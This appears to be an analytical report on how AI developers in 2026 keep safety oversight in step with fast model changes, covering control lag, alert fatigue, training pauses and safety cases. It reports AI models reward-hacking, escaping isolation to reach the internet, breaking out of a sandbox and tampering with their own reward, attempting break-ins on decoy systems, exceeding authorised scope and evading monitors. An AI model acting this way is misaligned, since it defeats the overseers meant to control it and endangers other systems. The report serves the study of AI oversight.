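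Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). The August 2026 report covered the period to 15 July and appeared 30 days later, so even a new report describes the company as it was a month earlier.

### Control lag

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give this mismatch a name, control lag, and write it as

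τ_capability < τ_response

The left side is the typical time between important changes to the AI systems in use. The right side is the time needed to assess such a change and implement an adequate response.

OpenAI kept up with its models if rebuilding its research systems and restarting the largest run counts as a response, since that took 39 days and new model versions arrived about every 60 days. If the response has to include a new Preparedness Framework, the company was far behind. The rebuild also may not have been adequate, since a model reached the internet 23 days after the restart.

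Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the inequality doesn't show that safeguards are failing or even falling behind. Existing restrictions may already cover the new system, or the developer can delay its use until a response is ready. Their paper is conceptual and measures neither quantity.

The 2026 incidents suggest that failures can also happen when a suitable response already exists. The July attack was such a case if OpenAI's existing product safeguards would have stopped it. A long interval between revisions is a reason to check whether the old rules still cover what the models do, but it doesn't show whether they do.

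### Revising faster

One remedy is to revise monitors and rules more often. Noticing problems sooner also helps, and the earlier delay example showed why this can matter more than the number of revisions. OpenAI's September alert, for example, came while the training run was still under way.

However, people still have to respond to fast alerts. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

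Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 agent sessions a day, catches all ten that contain a real violation and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces about 110 alarms, of which 100 are false. If each takes 30 minutes, the alarms need 55 hours of attention, or seven full working days. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 91% of the time. (These numbers are invented, since neither company has published its own.)

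*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. People who only supervise an automated system also lose skills because they get little practice at the work, which leaves them less prepared when the system fails. Much of the paper's evidence concerns ordinary users of AI and other automated systems, so it doesn't show how quickly a trained security team would tire.

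Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, and human reviewers had to decide on each flag. Some reviewers dismissed valid flags as false alarms, so the faulty tasks stayed in training longer. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which will probably mean more work per flag unless the monitors also become more accurate.

OpenAI's rule offers partial protection because an unresolved alarm leads to a pause, but it doesn't help when a tired reviewer confidently makes the wrong decision. Automatic blocking, as in Anthropic's new classifier, takes effect without a reviewer, but it can stop legitimate work by mistake.

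A company can also loosen its written rules as easily as it tightens them. Anthropic's February rewrite removed a pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic did pause some work that summer, so loosening a rule doesn't always make a company less careful, but when the rules don't require a pause, the decision depends on whoever is in charge at the time.

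A new rule can also take a long time to affect a model. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models did not yet fully reflect the new version and that OpenAI was still exploring ways to train them on it. Rewriting the Model Spec every month would probably have widened the gap between its rules and the models' behavior.

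### Slowing the fast loop

A developer can instead pause changes so that review can catch up. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks and software in which a model practises) faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

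To test how much harm such faults can do, Anthropic also deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated tests afterwards, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Because the experiment concentrated the faulty environments, it can't show how much harm the freeze prevented, but the results suggest that a month of checking was worthwhile.

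Pausing one kind of work doesn't necessarily slow a company down. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework, and imposed stricter controls. In the following week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculates that the increase offset about 85% of the decrease.

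Those figures imply that Astra-class work had been about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2%. OpenAI interprets this as researchers finding other uses for the computers. That may be harmless, since the restrictions applied to the most dangerous model and the others were presumably weaker. But a developer who wants time to check everything has to limit total training, or the unchecked work will move to other models.

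Monitoring itself slows training a little. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If both have to share a fixed amount of computing power, the company can run about 17% less of that activity.

A longer pause delays development, as happened with parts of OpenAI's Astra. It can also delay safety research, which uses the same systems, so OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first. Competitors that don't pause also gain ground, which was the worry behind Anthropic's February change to its rules. By August Anthropic was calling for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together, which neither company can provide alone.

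A pause also achieves little unless somebody uses it to find faults. The July pause led to stronger isolation, but a settings mistake still let a model out of isolation in September. During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had its own agents attack the research systems, which probably helped more than waiting longer would have.

### Requiring evidence before training continues

Under the third approach, training stops at set points until someone shows that it is safe to continue. The GPT-2 runs that were paused until late labels arrived used a simple version of this rule. The length of the revision interval matters less under this approach, because training has to wait for the revisions.

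On 28 September, OpenAI published a proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries already use them. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. It also kept frontier training off the live internet.

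Under ordinary monitoring, training continues until somebody finds a problem, so a missed problem causes no delay but may do a lot of harm later. A required review changes that default, because an unanswered question delays the model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

The main objection is that the evidence may be wrong. Anthropic found that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in its 2026 incidents. OpenAI's tests had also missed the failures of its long-horizon model. Both companies added tests based on these failures, which is sensible but mainly guards against similar ones.

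*Path to Astra* shows how good such evidence can look. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July attack and added decoy systems that a model could try to break into instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted a break-in in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. But a model that passes 300 independent tests without a violation could still have a true violation rate as high as 1% (at the 95% confidence level). At that rate, 10,000 similar runs would produce about 100 violations, and real use is rarely as similar to the tests as this calculation assumes.

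Evidence about one model may not hold for its successor either. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. Four weeks later, Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), described GPT-6.1 Astra as not reliably staying within its authorised scope. The tests stopped that release, but a safety case written for Astra would not have covered the new version.

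When developers rely on a monitor's verdicts as evidence, also using them as a training penalty can make them less accurate, as happened in Wong and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic therefore modified its new classifier before using it in training environments, so that models would have no incentive to evade it.

Someone also has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both belong to organisations that lose out from a delay. Outside reviewers could help if they have enough access, but as of 22 October METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they had found.
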